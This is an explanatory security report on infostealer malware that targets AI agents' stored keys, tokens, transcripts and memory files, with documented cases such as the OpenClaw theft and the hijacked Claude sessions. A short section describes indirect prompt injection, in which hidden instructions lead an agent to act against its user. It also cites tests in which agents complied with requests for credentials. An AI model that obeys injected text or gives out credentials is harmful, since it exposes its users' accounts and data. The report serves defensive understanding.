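# Personal AI agents as stores of credentials and targets of infostealer malware

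## What are infostealers, and why do AI agents matter to them?

An infostealer is malware that copies passwords, login cookies, cryptocurrency wallets and other valuable data from an infected computer and sends them to its operator. Criminals have bought and sold such data for years. AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. Many of them run on the user's own computer, where they store credentials for the accounts they use and a record of the user's requests. An agent therefore gathers on one machine much the same kind of data that criminals already steal and sell.

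*Infostealers Have Found a New Target* (Rubín) reports that infostealer operators have added Claude, Codex, Cursor and other AI programming tools to their malware's collection lists, which already included browsers and wallets. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, October 2026) reports a warning from the security company Symantec about another infostealer that targets these tools' credentials.

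### From infection to sale

The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *The silent heist* (2026) illustrates a typical theft with a composite case drawn from several real incidents. Alice, who works from home on her own laptop, downloads a free text editor from a website that looks genuine, but the installer is an infostealer. Most infections, like hers, don't target a particular person. Specialists in spreading malware, called traffers, place links in phishing messages, advertisements, search results and pirated software, and infect whichever machines they can. Some campaigns target a particular industry when buyers ask for it.

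Once the malware runs on Alice's laptop, it takes the work username and password she had saved in her browser. Infostealers can also take cookies, card details, emails, chat logs, documents and the credentials for company networks. *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026) explains that sophisticated malware on a machine can read the files and memory where the browser keeps its cookies, or wait for the user to log in to something new. The malware then uploads what it finds to a server that the criminals control. Many infostealers can delete themselves afterwards, so the laptop may look clean while the stolen credentials still work.

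The data stolen from one machine is called a stealer log. Okta, which sells login and identity software, examined a batch of logs released on the messaging service Telegram in August 2026 as the sort of free sample that sellers use to attract subscribers. Each infected machine had its own folder of files containing login details, session tokens and API keys. Buyers have search tools for finding the accounts they want. Alice's log is sold in a package with others on a dark-web market, where a criminal called Bob buys it and finds a login for her employer. He gets into the company's network, copies sensitive data for extortion and encrypts the company's systems. He didn't have to write malware or infect any machines to get the login, because he could buy the log.

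This division of labour makes the business easy to enter. Under malware-as-a-service, developers rent out an infostealer for a monthly fee that includes updates and technical support. The renter gets a web dashboard for producing copies of the malware, organising the stolen data and counting the infected machines. Boyton and Sancho's *From Stealers to Systems* describes a more recent arrangement that costs nothing up front. The operators supply the malware and the infrastructure, and the affiliates who spread it keep most of the revenue, in some cases 70 to 80% or more. One such programme, run by a group called the CLR Team, had over 150 users and took in more than 30,000 logs in six months. To join, new affiliates mainly had to answer a set of questions from a Telegram bot.

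### Passwords, keys and tokens

The kind of credential in a log determines what a buyer can do with it. Many services now ask for a second proof besides a password, such as a code from a phone, which is called two-factor authentication. Alice's employer had not set this up for the services Bob reached, so the password was enough to log in.

Programs mostly use other credentials, such as API keys. An API key is a long string that a program sends with its requests to a service, which bills the key's owner for the program's usage. It usually stays valid for a long time. To let an agent use a commercial language model, a user can create a key on the provider's website and paste it into the agent's configuration file. This is quick, but it leaves the key there in plain text.

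OAuth is a standard way for an application to get limited access to a user's account without the user's password (Hardt, 2012, *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*). When a user allows an agent to read a calendar, the calendar service issues the agent an access token. The access token is normally short-lived, but a longer-lasting refresh token lets the agent get new ones without asking the user again. The US standards institute NIST warns in *Session Management* that both tokens may remain valid long after the user's session has ended and the user has left.

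A session token does a similar job for a person using a browser. After the person logs in, the service issues the token, a secret usually stored in a cookie, and the browser sends it with each later request. The person can then stay signed in, sometimes for days, without retyping the password.

In their usual form, API keys, access tokens and session tokens are all bearer credentials. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in the same ways as any other holder. The holder does not have to prove anything else, so a stolen copy works as well as the original. Using a stolen copy from another machine, as if one were the owner, is called replay.

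Suppose Alice's employer had required a code from her phone as well as her password. She logs in with both, and the company's site gives her browser a session cookie, which the infostealer then copies. Bob buys the cookie, loads it into his own browser and opens the site. The site recognizes a valid session and shows him Alice's account. Two-factor authentication doesn't stop him, because the site requires the code only at login and the cookie comes from a session where Alice has already logged in.

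Anthropic has warned customers that infostealers are stealing session cookies for Claude, after which someone else uses up what the account's owner has paid for (Arntz, 2026, *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense*).

Replaying a stolen token does not always work. The token may have expired, some organisations accept connections only from known network addresses, and some watch for their employees' data in stolen logs and lock the accounts they find. Even so, Boyton and Sancho argue that two-factor authentication and passkeys (login keys that stay on the user's device) have made stolen passwords less useful, and that thieves have turned to session tokens and other material that still works against better-defended accounts. This shift matters for agents because an agent that works unattended cannot type in a code from a phone, so it tends to rely on stored keys and tokens.

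### What an agent connects to

*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu et al., 2026) defines an agent as a hybrid of ordinary software and AI models. The language model plans the work, a memory stores what the agent has learned and done, and tools let it act on the outside world, for instance by reading a file, sending an email or running a command. A plain chatbot can answer a question without this memory or these tools, and it has far less use for credentials.

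A personal agent acts for its user across everyday accounts such as email, calendars and messaging. The prominent example is OpenClaw, an open-source program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger that takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It was called Clawdbot until Anthropic's lawyers objected to the resemblance to "Claude", then Moltbot for three days in January 2026, and reports from that month use the older names. The announcement of the current name promised users "Your infrastructure. Your keys. Your data." OpenClaw appeals to users because they need not keep their data on a company's server. But if they run it on a laptop, their keys and data are stored there, where infostealers look for them.

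Coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cursor, read, write and run code on a developer's machine. Their users tend to have access to an employer's source code, databases and cloud services as well as their own data.

Two kinds of add-on extend what either sort of agent can do. The Model Context Protocol, or MCP, is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. It lets a developer link an agent to a ticketing system, for example, without writing a new connector for each product. Skills are installable packages of instructions and code that give an agent a new ability. Each connection may need its own credential, and Rubín notes that the local settings for MCP can include API keys and other login details. If those settings include a reusable key, a thief who steals them can access whatever that key opens. The stolen settings will not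 always give access to every connected service, because some connections use short-lived credentials or ask the user for approval, and some keep their secrets in storage that the operating system protects.

Unlike a list of passwords, conversation histories can help a thief work out which stolen keys are worth trying. A developer's exchanges with a coding agent can include source code, the names of internal systems and the problems a team is stuck on. Targeting agent data also takes criminals little effort. Many infostealers fetch their list of things to collect from the operator's server, so an operator can often add a newly popular agent without rebuilding the malware or infecting anyone again.

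### How large the trade is

Rubín works for Gen Digital, which makes Norton antivirus. In the first half of 2026, Gen Digital detected infostealers among more than 3.3 million of its protected users, and the monthly number stayed above 500,000.

A detection means that Gen's software identified something on a customer's machine as an infostealer. The software may well have blocked the malware before it could run, so the 3.3 million figure is not a count of victims. It is also not a worldwide total, because it leaves out everyone who does not use Gen's products, including people with no protection at all, who are presumably easier targets. And it covers every infostealer, whether or not it looks for agent data, so it shows the size of the trade that now targets agents, but not how many agent users have lost anything.

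Detection counts can also rise for reasons that have little to do with criminal activity. Gen Digital's *Threat Intelligence, January to June 2026* (2026) attributes part of a 61.6% increase in blocked technical-support scams to a new filter that catches more of them. It also describes a jump in January that at first looked like the work of Kimsuky, a North Korean espionage group. Analysts traced it to malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's computers.

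Flashpoint, a threat intelligence company, instead monitors the markets and Telegram channels where criminals exchange logs. Its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) gives 7.4 million infected machines and 1.7 billion stolen credentials for the same six months, or about 230 credentials per machine. This is closer to a count of actual thefts, though double counting is hard to avoid because criminals repackage and resell old data. The two companies' totals measure different things, so the ratio between them isn't meaningful. Both companies also sell protection against the problem they are measuring. Still, Flashpoint's count would have to be very wrong for the true number of infected machines to be below a million.

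### Malware theft and prompt injection

Most research on agent security has focused on a different danger, prompt injection, in which hostile text misleads the agent itself. Kim and colleagues describe an indirect form, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the agent reads. The agent may follow those instructions as though they came from its user. If it does, it causes the damage using permissions the user gave it, and the attacker needs no malware on the machine.

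An infostealer running on a computer copies an agent's files as it would copy a browser's, even if the agent is switched off. Rubín states that these thefts do not point to a vulnerability in any AI model or agent. An agent whose model ignored every hostile instruction would still lose its stored keys to an infostealer. Conversely, antivirus software may detect nothing wrong when an agent follows instructions on a web page to forward a private document. The subject here is theft by malware, so prompt injection is covered only where hostile text helps get the malware onto the machine.

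## What does an agent keep on the user's machine?

Rubín divides the data that agents store on a computer into access and context. Access is anything that opens an account or a connected service, such as an API key or a login token. Context is anything that reveals whose accounts they are and what they hold, such as past conversations and project names. A browser's cookie store contains mostly access, while an agent's files usually contain plenty of both.

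### Access: keys, tokens and connection settings

An agent that uses a commercial language model keeps either an API key the user pasted in or, if the user logs in with a subscription, the tokens from that login. A personal agent also needs credentials for the chat apps through which it takes instructions. According to OpenClaw's own inventory, *Secrets, storage, and logs*, an installation may hold WhatsApp login data and tokens for Telegram, Discord and Slack.

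The agent also stores secrets for its MCP connections. An MCP server is a program that passes the agent's requests to an outside service in a form the service accepts, and it often needs a credential for that service. The settings for a database, for example, may contain its address, username and password in a single line. If a service uses OAuth, OpenClaw saves the access token, the refresh token and a secret that identifies the agent as a registered application. Some services require this secret to renew an access token, but a thief who copies the whole store gets it too.

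OpenClaw also identifies a device by a cryptographic key pair. *Credentials & Secrets*, an unofficial guide from early 2026, lists this key pair among the stored files. The device proves its identity by signing a message with the private key, which it never sends, so someone listening on the network learns nothing reusable. But if the private key is in an ordinary file, a thief who copies the file can sign messages as that device.

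Coding agents mostly use credentials already on the machine. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) lists an SSH key (used to log in to servers and code hosts), a GitHub access token, a saved cloud login and a token for publishing software packages. All of these stay on disk if the developer uninstalls the agent.

### Context: transcripts, memory and instructions

Agents save transcripts of their sessions so that conversations can resume. An OpenClaw transcript can contain private messages, the contents of files the agent opened, the output of commands it ran and any secrets the user pasted in. Memory files carry facts, such as a client's name or a project decision, from one session to the next. Instruction files describe how the agent should behave. For a coding agent, they often explain how a project is built and which systems it depends on.

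Rubín also found account details in agents' files, including email addresses, organisation identifiers, subscription types, billing status and recent projects. These would help a criminal identify valuable victims and write convincing phishing messages. His most serious example is an employee who uses an assistant to develop a confidential prototype. If the assistant's history were stolen, it could expose the invention before the company has patented it, and the company couldn't reverse the leak the way it can cancel a stolen key.

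The same file can provide both access and context. A transcript that contains a database password gives its reader access to the database, and an MCP setting still reveals the name of an internal system after the key stored with it has expired. OpenClaw automatically removes text that looks like a secret from logs and transcripts, and users can't turn this off. But the filter matches patterns, so it may miss an unusual password, and OpenClaw still warns that transcripts can include pasted secrets.

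### Why secrets end up in readable files

API keys end up in configuration files largely because this makes setup quick. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), a yearly study of leaked credentials, GitGuardian criticises the official guides for popular MCP servers. Many of these guides show users how to put an API key directly into a configuration file or into the command that starts the server. Skverer (2025), in *State of MCP Server Security 2025*, traces the habit to the protocol's launch in November 2024, when almost all of the first sample servers relied on long-lived credentials, such as personal access tokens for GitHub and a plain username and password for the Postgres database. The maintainers later corrected the official examples, but by then thousands of developers had followed the pattern in their own servers.

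Many tools also read their keys from environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Developers adopted them partly to keep keys out of source code. But an environment variable disappears when the program stops, so it has to be supplied again at the next start, often from a plaintext file. Trail of Bits' *Insecure credential storage plagues MCP* (2025) describes this arrangement in the official servers for Google Maps, Postgres and GitLab. Many services that people want to connect don't support OAuth, so their servers have to use a long-lived key. Docker's *Managing Secrets* describes a similar file for the company's own agent. Only the file's owner can open it, but the keys inside are in plain text.

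Credentials are harder to protect when an agent runs unattended. Suppose an agent checks its user's email at six every morning and the computer restarts overnight. If the agent encrypted its credentials with a password, someone would have to type it before the agent could check the email. To run unattended, the agent must recover its credentials without a person's help, and other programs on the same account can often recover them in the same way.

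Agents are not unusual in storing credentials in plaintext. Wrangler, a command-line tool for Cloudflare's cloud platform, gained an option in June 2026 to encrypt its login tokens with a key held in the operating system's keychain. The tokens still stay in a plaintext file unless the user opts in, according to Cloudflare's *Store Wrangler's OAuth credentials in your OS keychain* (2026).

### Why other programs can read them

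Desktop operating systems mostly control access to files by user account, so a program can usually open any file that the person who started it can open. An infostealer that someone launches by mistake can therefore read the agent's files without an administrator's password. However, macOS asks the user before an application opens certain folders, and some keychains release a secret only to the program that saved it.

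OpenClaw recommends two common precautions, limiting its files to the owner's account and using full-disk encryption, but neither stops malware running as the owner from reading those files. The account limit keeps out other people who share the computer. Encryption protects a laptop stolen while it is switched off, but once the owner has logged in, the system decrypts files for any program with permission to read them. OpenClaw acknowledges that any process with access to the disk can read its transcripts, and suggests a separate user account or a separate machine for stronger isolation. Rubín cautions that encryption by the agent itself also achieves little if the key is stored next to the database, or if the application unlocks the data for every program the user runs.

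The agent also has the user's permissions, so it can create more copies of a secret. Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026), in *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,*, reconstruct a typical case with dummy values. A user asks OpenClaw to debug a local project. The agent searches for likely configuration files, opens one that contains credentials, and repeats some of its contents in its answer. If the transcript filter misses the credentials, they end up in the transcript as well as the original file.

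### What OpenClaw stores by default

OpenClaw has changed its credential storage several times. Cloud Security Alliance's *OpenClaw Threat Model* describes an earlier state in which OAuth tokens, API keys and device-pairing credentials were in unencrypted text files. According to OpenClaw Hunt's *OpenClaw 2026.2.23 Release Features* (2026), a February 2026 release added tools for finding plaintext secrets and moving them elsewhere. A user can now replace a key in the settings with a reference to a password manager or a similar store. When OpenClaw starts, it looks up the real key and holds it in memory.

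Replacing plaintext credentials with references remains optional. OpenClaw stated in its May 2026 documentation that "Plaintext still works" and that users must switch each credential separately. References don't cover OAuth refresh tokens or other credentials that change while the program runs. Old backups and copied settings may still contain the original keys, so OpenClaw advises users to consider the move complete only when an audit finds no plaintext. By August, OpenClaw had also documented a shared secret store and a proxy that handles secrets in outgoing traffic.

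As of September 2026, OpenClaw keeps model logins, MCP tokens and transcripts in local SQLite databases rather than the separate text files it used before. SQLite doesn't encrypt data by default, and infostealers have for years read the cookies that Chrome and Firefox store in the same format. The change may make OpenClaw more reliable, but it does little to prevent theft. Someone who installs OpenClaw today using the quickest setup will still have reusable credentials on disk.

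In early 2026, when OpenClaw had just become popular, GitGuardian found more than 180 secrets in workspaces that its users had published on GitHub, presumably without realising what was in them. One secret gave access to a healthcare company's entire internal documentation, and another gave full control of a financial technology company's server cluster. An infostealer could also reach the files of users who never published anything, which such a search doesn't cover.

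### Academic studies of OpenClaw

Akhond and colleagues come closest to studying stored credentials. They collected more than 25,000 Reddit posts from January to July 2026 and used two language models to pick out those that might concern security. People then reviewed the 1,218 candidates and kept 162. They also kept 180 of the 358 issues labelled as security-related in OpenClaw's GitHub repository. Two annotators independently classified each report using a standard catalogue of software weaknesses, and a third person settled disagreements.

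The reports contained 521 instances of weaknesses. Of these, 35 (6.7%) involved how secrets were handled, most often credentials with too little protection, and 96 (18.4%) involved exposure of sensitive data more generally. One Reddit user complained, "It keeps your logins, bank tokens, and keys in basic text files".

The 6.7% is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how many installations store keys in plaintext. People post when something goes wrong or worries them, and a plaintext key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it. The researchers also didn't confirm that each weakness was exploitable. Their study is better evidence that users recognise the problem than of how common it is.

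Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tested six agents: OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies have built on it. Their 205 test cases cover 13 kinds of attack, and each measures whether an agent carries out a harmful request. In the tests that asked for credentials, Tencent's QClaw running Claude Sonnet 4 complied 85.71% of the time, while OpenClaw running Kimi K2.5 complied 28.57% of the time. These figures equal 6/7 and 2/7, which suggests that this category had only seven tests, or perhaps fourteen. The gap is still large, but the two setups differ in both agent and model, so either could be responsible. The results are less relevant to theft by malware, which bypasses the agent.

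A third study, *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026), compares whole designs, classifying eight agent platforms by features such as architecture, security and place of deployment. For OpenClaw, it draws on vulnerability databases, academic research and assessments by five companies, including Microsoft and CrowdStrike. None of the eight platforms both runs primarily on the user's own machine and has "enterprise-grade" security, meaning security suitable for a large company. Eight is a small sample, and the result depends on how the study defines "enterprise-grade". The result is consistent with OpenClaw's documentation, which leaves much of the protection of credentials to the user.

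### How MCP servers handle credentials

Writing about agent security, including Ganesan's paper, often cites Skverer's study of 5,205 open-source MCP servers, which the security company Astrix published in October 2025. The study reports that 88% of the servers need a credential, 53% use static ones (long-lived API keys or personal access tokens) and 8.5% use OAuth. Among API keys, 79% reach the server through environment variables.

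Skverer's team had a language model read the introductory README file from each of 5,205 GitHub repositories, but didn't inspect the servers' code. About 30% of the repositories didn't contain a real server, leaving roughly 3,600. The search also favoured popular projects, because GitHub returns only the first 1,000 results for a query and the team sorted them by number of stars.

Skverer himself doubts the 88%, since the model probably misjudged whether some servers needed credentials. That figure combines the 53% of servers with static credentials, the 8.5% with OAuth, and the 26.4% that the model classed as "unknown". If none of the "unknown" servers needed credentials, the total would fall to about 62%. The finding about static credentials is more reliable. Among the servers whose credential type the model could identify, about 86% used them. However, the study gives every server equal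 weight, regardless of how many users it has. It is also more than a year old, a long time for a protocol that only appeared in late 2024.

GitGuardian scanned public code on GitHub during 2025 and found 24,008 different secrets in MCP-related configuration files. When it tested them, 2,117 (8.8%) still worked. They were mainly keys for Google and for web-search services, database logins, and tokens for workplace tools such as Notion and Figma.

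The figure of 2,117 is a minimum, because GitGuardian can't test many kinds of secret. We also can't calculate a rate from it, since GitGuardian doesn't say how many MCP files it scanned. Most people never publish these files, and those who do may be less careful than average. But a key in a private file that an agent uses every day is much more likely to work than one that has been exposed publicly. Astrix and GitGuardian both sell tools for managing secrets, but their findings agree with the setup guides, which anyone can check.

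### One user's credentials

Carol, an invented freelance developer, runs a personal agent on her laptop. She connects it to her email, calendar, a Telegram bot, a code host, a cloud account and a model provider, using the quickest method for each. The table shows what the agent would typically keep on her laptop, though the details vary by provider and settings.

| Connection | Stored credential | Usual lifetime | Scope | Works from another machine? |
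|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | OAuth access and refresh tokens | Access token: about an hour. Refresh token: often months, or until revoked | The permissions she approved, such as reading and sending mail | Usually, though renewal may require the application's secret |
| Calendar, through MCP | OAuth access and refresh tokens | As for email | Reading and changing events | Usually, as for email |
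| Chat | Telegram bot token | Until she revokes it | The bot's own chats, not her personal account | Yes |
| Code host | Personal access token | From days to no expiry, as she chose | From one repository to everything she can reach | Yes, unless a client restricts network addresses |
| Cloud account | Access key | Until someone deletes or replaces it | Whatever her cloud user is allowed to do | Yes, unless a policy restricts it |
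| Model provider | API key | Until she revokes it | Use of the models at her expense, up to any spending limit | Yes |

Suppose an infostealer copies all this on Monday and someone buys the log on Thursday. The access tokens for Carol's email and calendar expired within hours, but the buyer can probably still use the refresh tokens to get new ones. The other four credentials still work unless she has noticed the theft and revoked them. They could keep working for a long time. GitGuardian retested a set of publicly leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022 and found that more than 64% still worked in January 2026.

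The log also contains Carol's transcripts, which show that she maintains a payment system for one client, that its test database has a known fault, and that she has a deadline on Friday. From these, the buyer can tell that her code-host token is worth trying first and which repository to look in.

The table lists each credential once, but Carol may have several copies. Her cloud key could be in the agent's settings, in the cloud provider's command-line tool and in an old transcript. GitGuardian examined data from Shai-Hulud 2, malware that spread through software packages in late 2025 and searched 6,943 machines for secrets. Each working secret appeared in about eight places on the same machine. More than half of these machines were automated build servers, so the number may differ for a laptop like Carol's. The malware didn't search agents' memory folders, which may have held more copies.

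## Which thefts of agent data have been documented?

In February 2026, an infostealer copied a user's OpenClaw files. Hudson Rock, which sells companies intelligence drawn from infostealer infections, obtained and described the stolen files. Later that year, other security companies found infostealers whose developers had deliberately added AI tools to their targets, and Anthropic told some customers that a thief had used their Claude accounts. The companies that analyzed the malware learned mostly what it searches for, which is weaker evidence of theft than the stolen files Hudson Rock examined.

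### The OpenClaw theft of February 2026

Hudson Rock had been expecting such a case. On 26 January, when OpenClaw was still called Clawdbot, Hudson Rock's *ClawdBot* (2026) introduced the term "cognitive context theft" for the loss of an agent's memory files, from which a thief could learn what someone is working on and whom they trust. The post's example, a memory file containing the password to a company's network, was a mock-up. On 16 February, Hudson Rock reported a real infection and published screenshots of the victim's folders and of some of the files.

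The malware took OpenClaw's main settings file, which held the user's email address, the location of the agent's workspace and a gateway token. The gateway is the part of OpenClaw that receives requests from the user's apps and devices, and the token shows that the sender has permission to make them. The malware also took the private key that identifies the user's device, the agent's memory files and the instruction file that shapes the agent's behaviour.

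Hudson Rock doesn't list a model provider's API key or an email token among the losses. A caption in its post mentions "authentication profiles" in the settings file, and the conclusion mentions a session token for the victim's AI models, but the post explains neither, so it is unclear how many of the user's connected accounts the thief could have opened with these files alone.

The malware had no component made for OpenClaw. It used what Hudson Rock calls a "broad file-grabbing routine", which collects files of certain types and from certain folders in case some contain secrets. Alon Gal, the company's chief technology officer, told The Hacker News (2026) that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer sold to criminals since late 2018. Gal based this on details of the infection. Hudson Rock didn't name the malware in its own post.

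Hudson Rock concludes that the malware captured the agent's data by accident. The firm's description leaves some doubt, because it gives OpenClaw's own folder as an example of the folder names the malware looked for. If the operator put that name on the list, somebody had thought about OpenClaw beforehand. But Hudson Rock may only mean that a general search happened to reach the folder.

### What the thief could have done

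In the post, Hudson Rock also speculates about what an attacker could do with the files. A thief with the gateway token could connect to the user's OpenClaw from another machine, but only if the gateway accepts outside connections. Hudson Rock adds that the thief could pose as one of the user's own apps when sending requests to the gateway, though this presumably also requires a way to reach it.

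The security company SecurityScorecard found hundreds of thousands of OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet at the time, according to The Hacker News. A stolen token would be far more useful against one of those than against a laptop that accepts no outside connections. Hudson Rock doesn't say whether this victim's installation was exposed.

Hudson Rock thinks the stolen private key could "potentially" let the thief pass checks that admit only trusted devices, and then reach encrypted logs or connected cloud services, but it reports no test of this. It also says the memory files "likely" contain private messages, calendar events and daily records of the user's activities. It bases this on the agent's instructions, which encouraged the agent to be bold about reading, organising and learning, and it quotes nothing from the memory files.

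According to an automated risk assessment cited in the post and produced by Hudson Rock's AI system, Enki, a thief could combine the tokens, keys and personal details into "a total compromise of the user's digital identity". Hudson Rock does not report that anyone connected to the agent, entered the user's accounts or otherwise used the stolen data.

### One infection, many reports

Several other outlets soon covered the case. SC Media's *Infostealer exfiltrates sensitive OpenClaw files* described it as one of the first public cases of its kind and kept Hudson Rock's conditions, including the exposed gateway. Other accounts were less precise. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infostealer Targets OpenClaw to Loot Victim’s Digital Life* attributed the claim of a "major shift" in infostealers to the researchers. But it also said that criminals "appear to be actively hunting for those secrets", although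 Hudson Rock had reported that the malware took the files by accident.

The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, also lists the theft in its public database of AI incidents. The AI-generated summary in the entry, *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data* (2026), states that infostealer malware "has targeted OpenClaw" and describes a danger to "users" in the plural. Huntress, another security company, later cited Hudson Rock when it warned that an infostealer could take OpenClaw settings along with a user's passwords.

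These accounts all trace back to the same infected computer, though a reader could easily count them as five or six incidents. The case shows that an ordinary infostealer can steal an agent's keys and memory without any special preparation. One case is not enough to estimate how often this happens. Someone would have to search a large collection of stealer logs for agents' files and estimate how many of the infected machines had an agent installed.

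### Malware that looks for AI tools

Analysts can learn what an infostealer looks for by taking a copy apart or by decoding the list of targets that the operator's server sends it. Either method gives good evidence of what the developer or operator wants, because someone had to add each AI product to the targets. The OpenClaw files, in contrast, may have been collected along with everything else.

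*Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* (Vincent and Rousseau, 2026), published on 27 May, describes a campaign that had impersonated AI developer tools since March. Vincent and Rousseau work for Straiker, a company that sells security for AI systems. The campaign used a variant of Amatera, an infostealer also known as ACRStealer. The malware's targets included Cline and Continue, two coding assistants that can hold API keys for several model providers. Vincent and Rousseau call it the first infostealer built specifically to steal API keys from AI coding assistants.

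That "first" is hard to verify, since a company knows only about the malware it has examined. AI tools were also a small part of the target list, which covered more than 65 browsers, 175 cryptocurrency wallet extensions and 100 desktop wallets, but only a few AI products. Claude Code was the campaign's main bait, yet it isn't among the AI targets that Vincent and Rousseau report. The operators seem to have wanted whatever a developer's machine might contain, and to have added AI keys recently.

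In August, SOCRadar's *Cracking Kynx* described an infostealer with a component made specifically to target eight AI and developer tools. SOCRadar, which sells threat intelligence, had examined a copy compiled on 3 June. Kynx is rented by subscription. Its seller advertised it on a Turkish forum for video-game cheats in January and admitted using Google's Gemini to help write it. SOCRadar could not confirm how Kynx reaches its victims, as Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) also notes. SOCRadar did not report how many infections there had been.

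In Gen Digital's broader September analysis, Rubín found that nine named malware families (groups of malware built on the same code) targeted AI tools. On Windows, Amatera targeted Cline and Continue, as Vincent and Rousseau had found four months earlier. Remus looked for Claude, Cursor and OpenCode. CallbackBeaver, a newer family that was spreading quickly, had added Claude and Cursor to its targets. On macOS, Djinn was collecting data from six products. The other five families, BeeStealer, STG Stealer, HydraStealer, APEX Stealer and Otter Stealer, were less common.

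Symantec's report on the infostealer Aoki followed on 15 October. According to Coker, Symantec first saw Aoki earlier in 2026, when it targeted browsers, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers but ignored AI files. The newest version steals credentials from most of the well-known coding assistants, along with keys for Amazon's cloud. Symantec does not know who is behind Aoki and found no connection to older malware, but the targeting of cryptocurrency suggests a financial motive.

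| Malware | AI products it looks for | Published by |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera (ACRStealer) | Cline, Continue | Vincent and Rousseau, May; Rubín, September |
| Kynx | Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Windsurf, Codeium, ChatGPT, VS Code | SOCRadar, August |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | Rubín, September |
| CallbackBeaver | Claude, Cursor | Rubín, September |
| Djinn (macOS) | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Rubín, September |
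| Aoki | Claude, Codex, Cursor, Gemini, ChatGPT, GitHub Copilot, JetBrains AI Assistant, Kiro | Symantec, October, reported by Coker |

The Aoki finding is particularly clear evidence that the developer's priorities changed, because Symantec compared versions of the same malware. A list from a single date can't show whether AI tools are a new interest.

### How much theft do these findings imply?

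All these companies sell protection or intelligence, so they benefit when customers worry about a new threat. This is a reason to treat their interpretations with caution, but there is much less reason to doubt their lists of targets, which other analysts with copies of the malware can check. For Amatera, two companies reached the same result by separate methods. Estimating the number of victims from a list of targets is harder.

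Gen Digital's figures come closest to a count of these thefts. Over three months, its software detected Amatera or Remus for tens of thousands of Windows users. The two groups of users may overlap, and the figures again count detections rather than successful infections. Some of those users presumably had none of the targeted AI tools installed, and so had no agent data to take. Gen Digital's monthly total for all infostealers is more than 500,000 users, so Amatera and Remus made up perhaps a few per cent of it, if the periods are comparable.

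Gen Digital counted more than 5,000 samples of CallbackBeaver in 30 days. A sample is a distinct copy of the malware, and one operator can produce many. A sample might infect hundreds of machines or none, so the count shows that the operators were busy but is a poor guide to how many people they robbed.

Rubín also writes that another infostealer adds AI agent data to its target list "almost every day". At that rate, the nine families he names would all have appeared in less than two weeks. He calls his list a snapshot, so there may well be others, but the published names support a slower pace.

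Symantec goes further and concludes from Aoki that criminals now consider AI credentials as valuable as payment cards and cryptocurrency wallets. A target list is poor evidence for this, because adding a product to one takes so little effort that an operator might do it for data worth very little. Better evidence would be the prices buyers pay for the credentials, or what thieves do with them.

### Stolen Claude sessions

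In late August 2026, Anthropic began signing some customers out of Claude and emailing them to explain that infostealers had copied their login sessions and somebody had used those sessions to get into their accounts. *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* (Zorz, 2026) quotes the emails at length. Anthropic named six families of malware: Vidar, Lumma, StealC, RedLine and Acreed on Windows, and Atomic Stealer on a small number of Macs.

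Montti (2026), in *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*, and Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Warning*, describe intruders who hijacked accounts to use Claude and used up the allowances that customers had paid for. Some customers also faced unauthorised charges, which Anthropic refunded. An open session would normally also let its holder read the account's saved conversations, but the published reports mention only the use of paid capacity.

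Anthropic told customers by email that it had "no reason to believe" the malware was related to Claude or had arrived through it. The company described general-purpose malware that usually comes with an unofficial download or a malicious app and copies whatever credentials it finds. "Your Claude session was likely one of the many things it collected," the company wrote. Phones and tablets did not appear to be involved. One customer who posted the email on Reddit traced the infection to a pirated game from a Russian underground forum.

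The company has an interest in clearing its own product, and "no reason to believe" is weaker than ruling something out. Still, its explanation fits the six infostealers it named, which are widely used and take browser cookies from everyone they infect. None of the six appears in the table of malware that looks specifically for AI tools.

Anthropic blamed a "bad actor" for the campaign. Six malware families would be a lot for one person or group to run, so whoever used the accounts may have bought at least some of the sessions from others. Such purchases are normal in this trade, but Anthropic has not described one.

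Of the documented incidents, this one has the clearest harm. A provider found misuse on its own service and gave money back because of it, which is more convincing than a security company's warning about what a thief might do. The emails, as Zorz quotes them, don't give the number of accounts affected. They also concern browser sessions, which could have been stolen from someone who had only chatted with Claude on its website and never installed an agent. The thefts therefore show that criminals will use a stolen AI account, but not that anyone has exploited an agent's memory or its connections to other services.

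### AI logins in older logs

Infostealers were collecting AI logins in bulk well before these thefts. SOCRadar's *The AI Agent Credential Crisis* (2026) counts more than 3.1 million records for OpenAI accounts in stealer logs from all of 2025. It also counts about 204,000 for Replit, a service for writing and running code online, and 186,000 for Hugging Face, where developers share AI models.

The OpenAI count includes both casual ChatGPT users and developers who pay for API access. SOCRadar counted roughly 704,000 infected machines in its data, an average of more than four OpenAI records per machine, so the number of people affected is presumably well below 3.1 million.

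Lumma produced over 56% of the logs in the study, RedLine just under 17% and StealC about 13%. SOCRadar attributes this to those families' share of the overall infostealer market and sees no special interest in AI among the attackers. All three families were also on Anthropic's list a year later.

In 2025, the number of compromised AI and developer accounts rose and fell with the general supply of infostealers. In May, police and their partners took down thousands of domains that Lumma's operators used to control the malware. The number of compromised accounts fell from 953,000 in the first quarter to 553,000 in the third, then recovered to 857,000 in the fourth as Lumma's operators rebuilt and newer families such as Acreed entered the market. This pattern also suggests that criminals were not hunting for AI accounts in particular. If they had been, one would expect the number to depend more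 on interest in AI.

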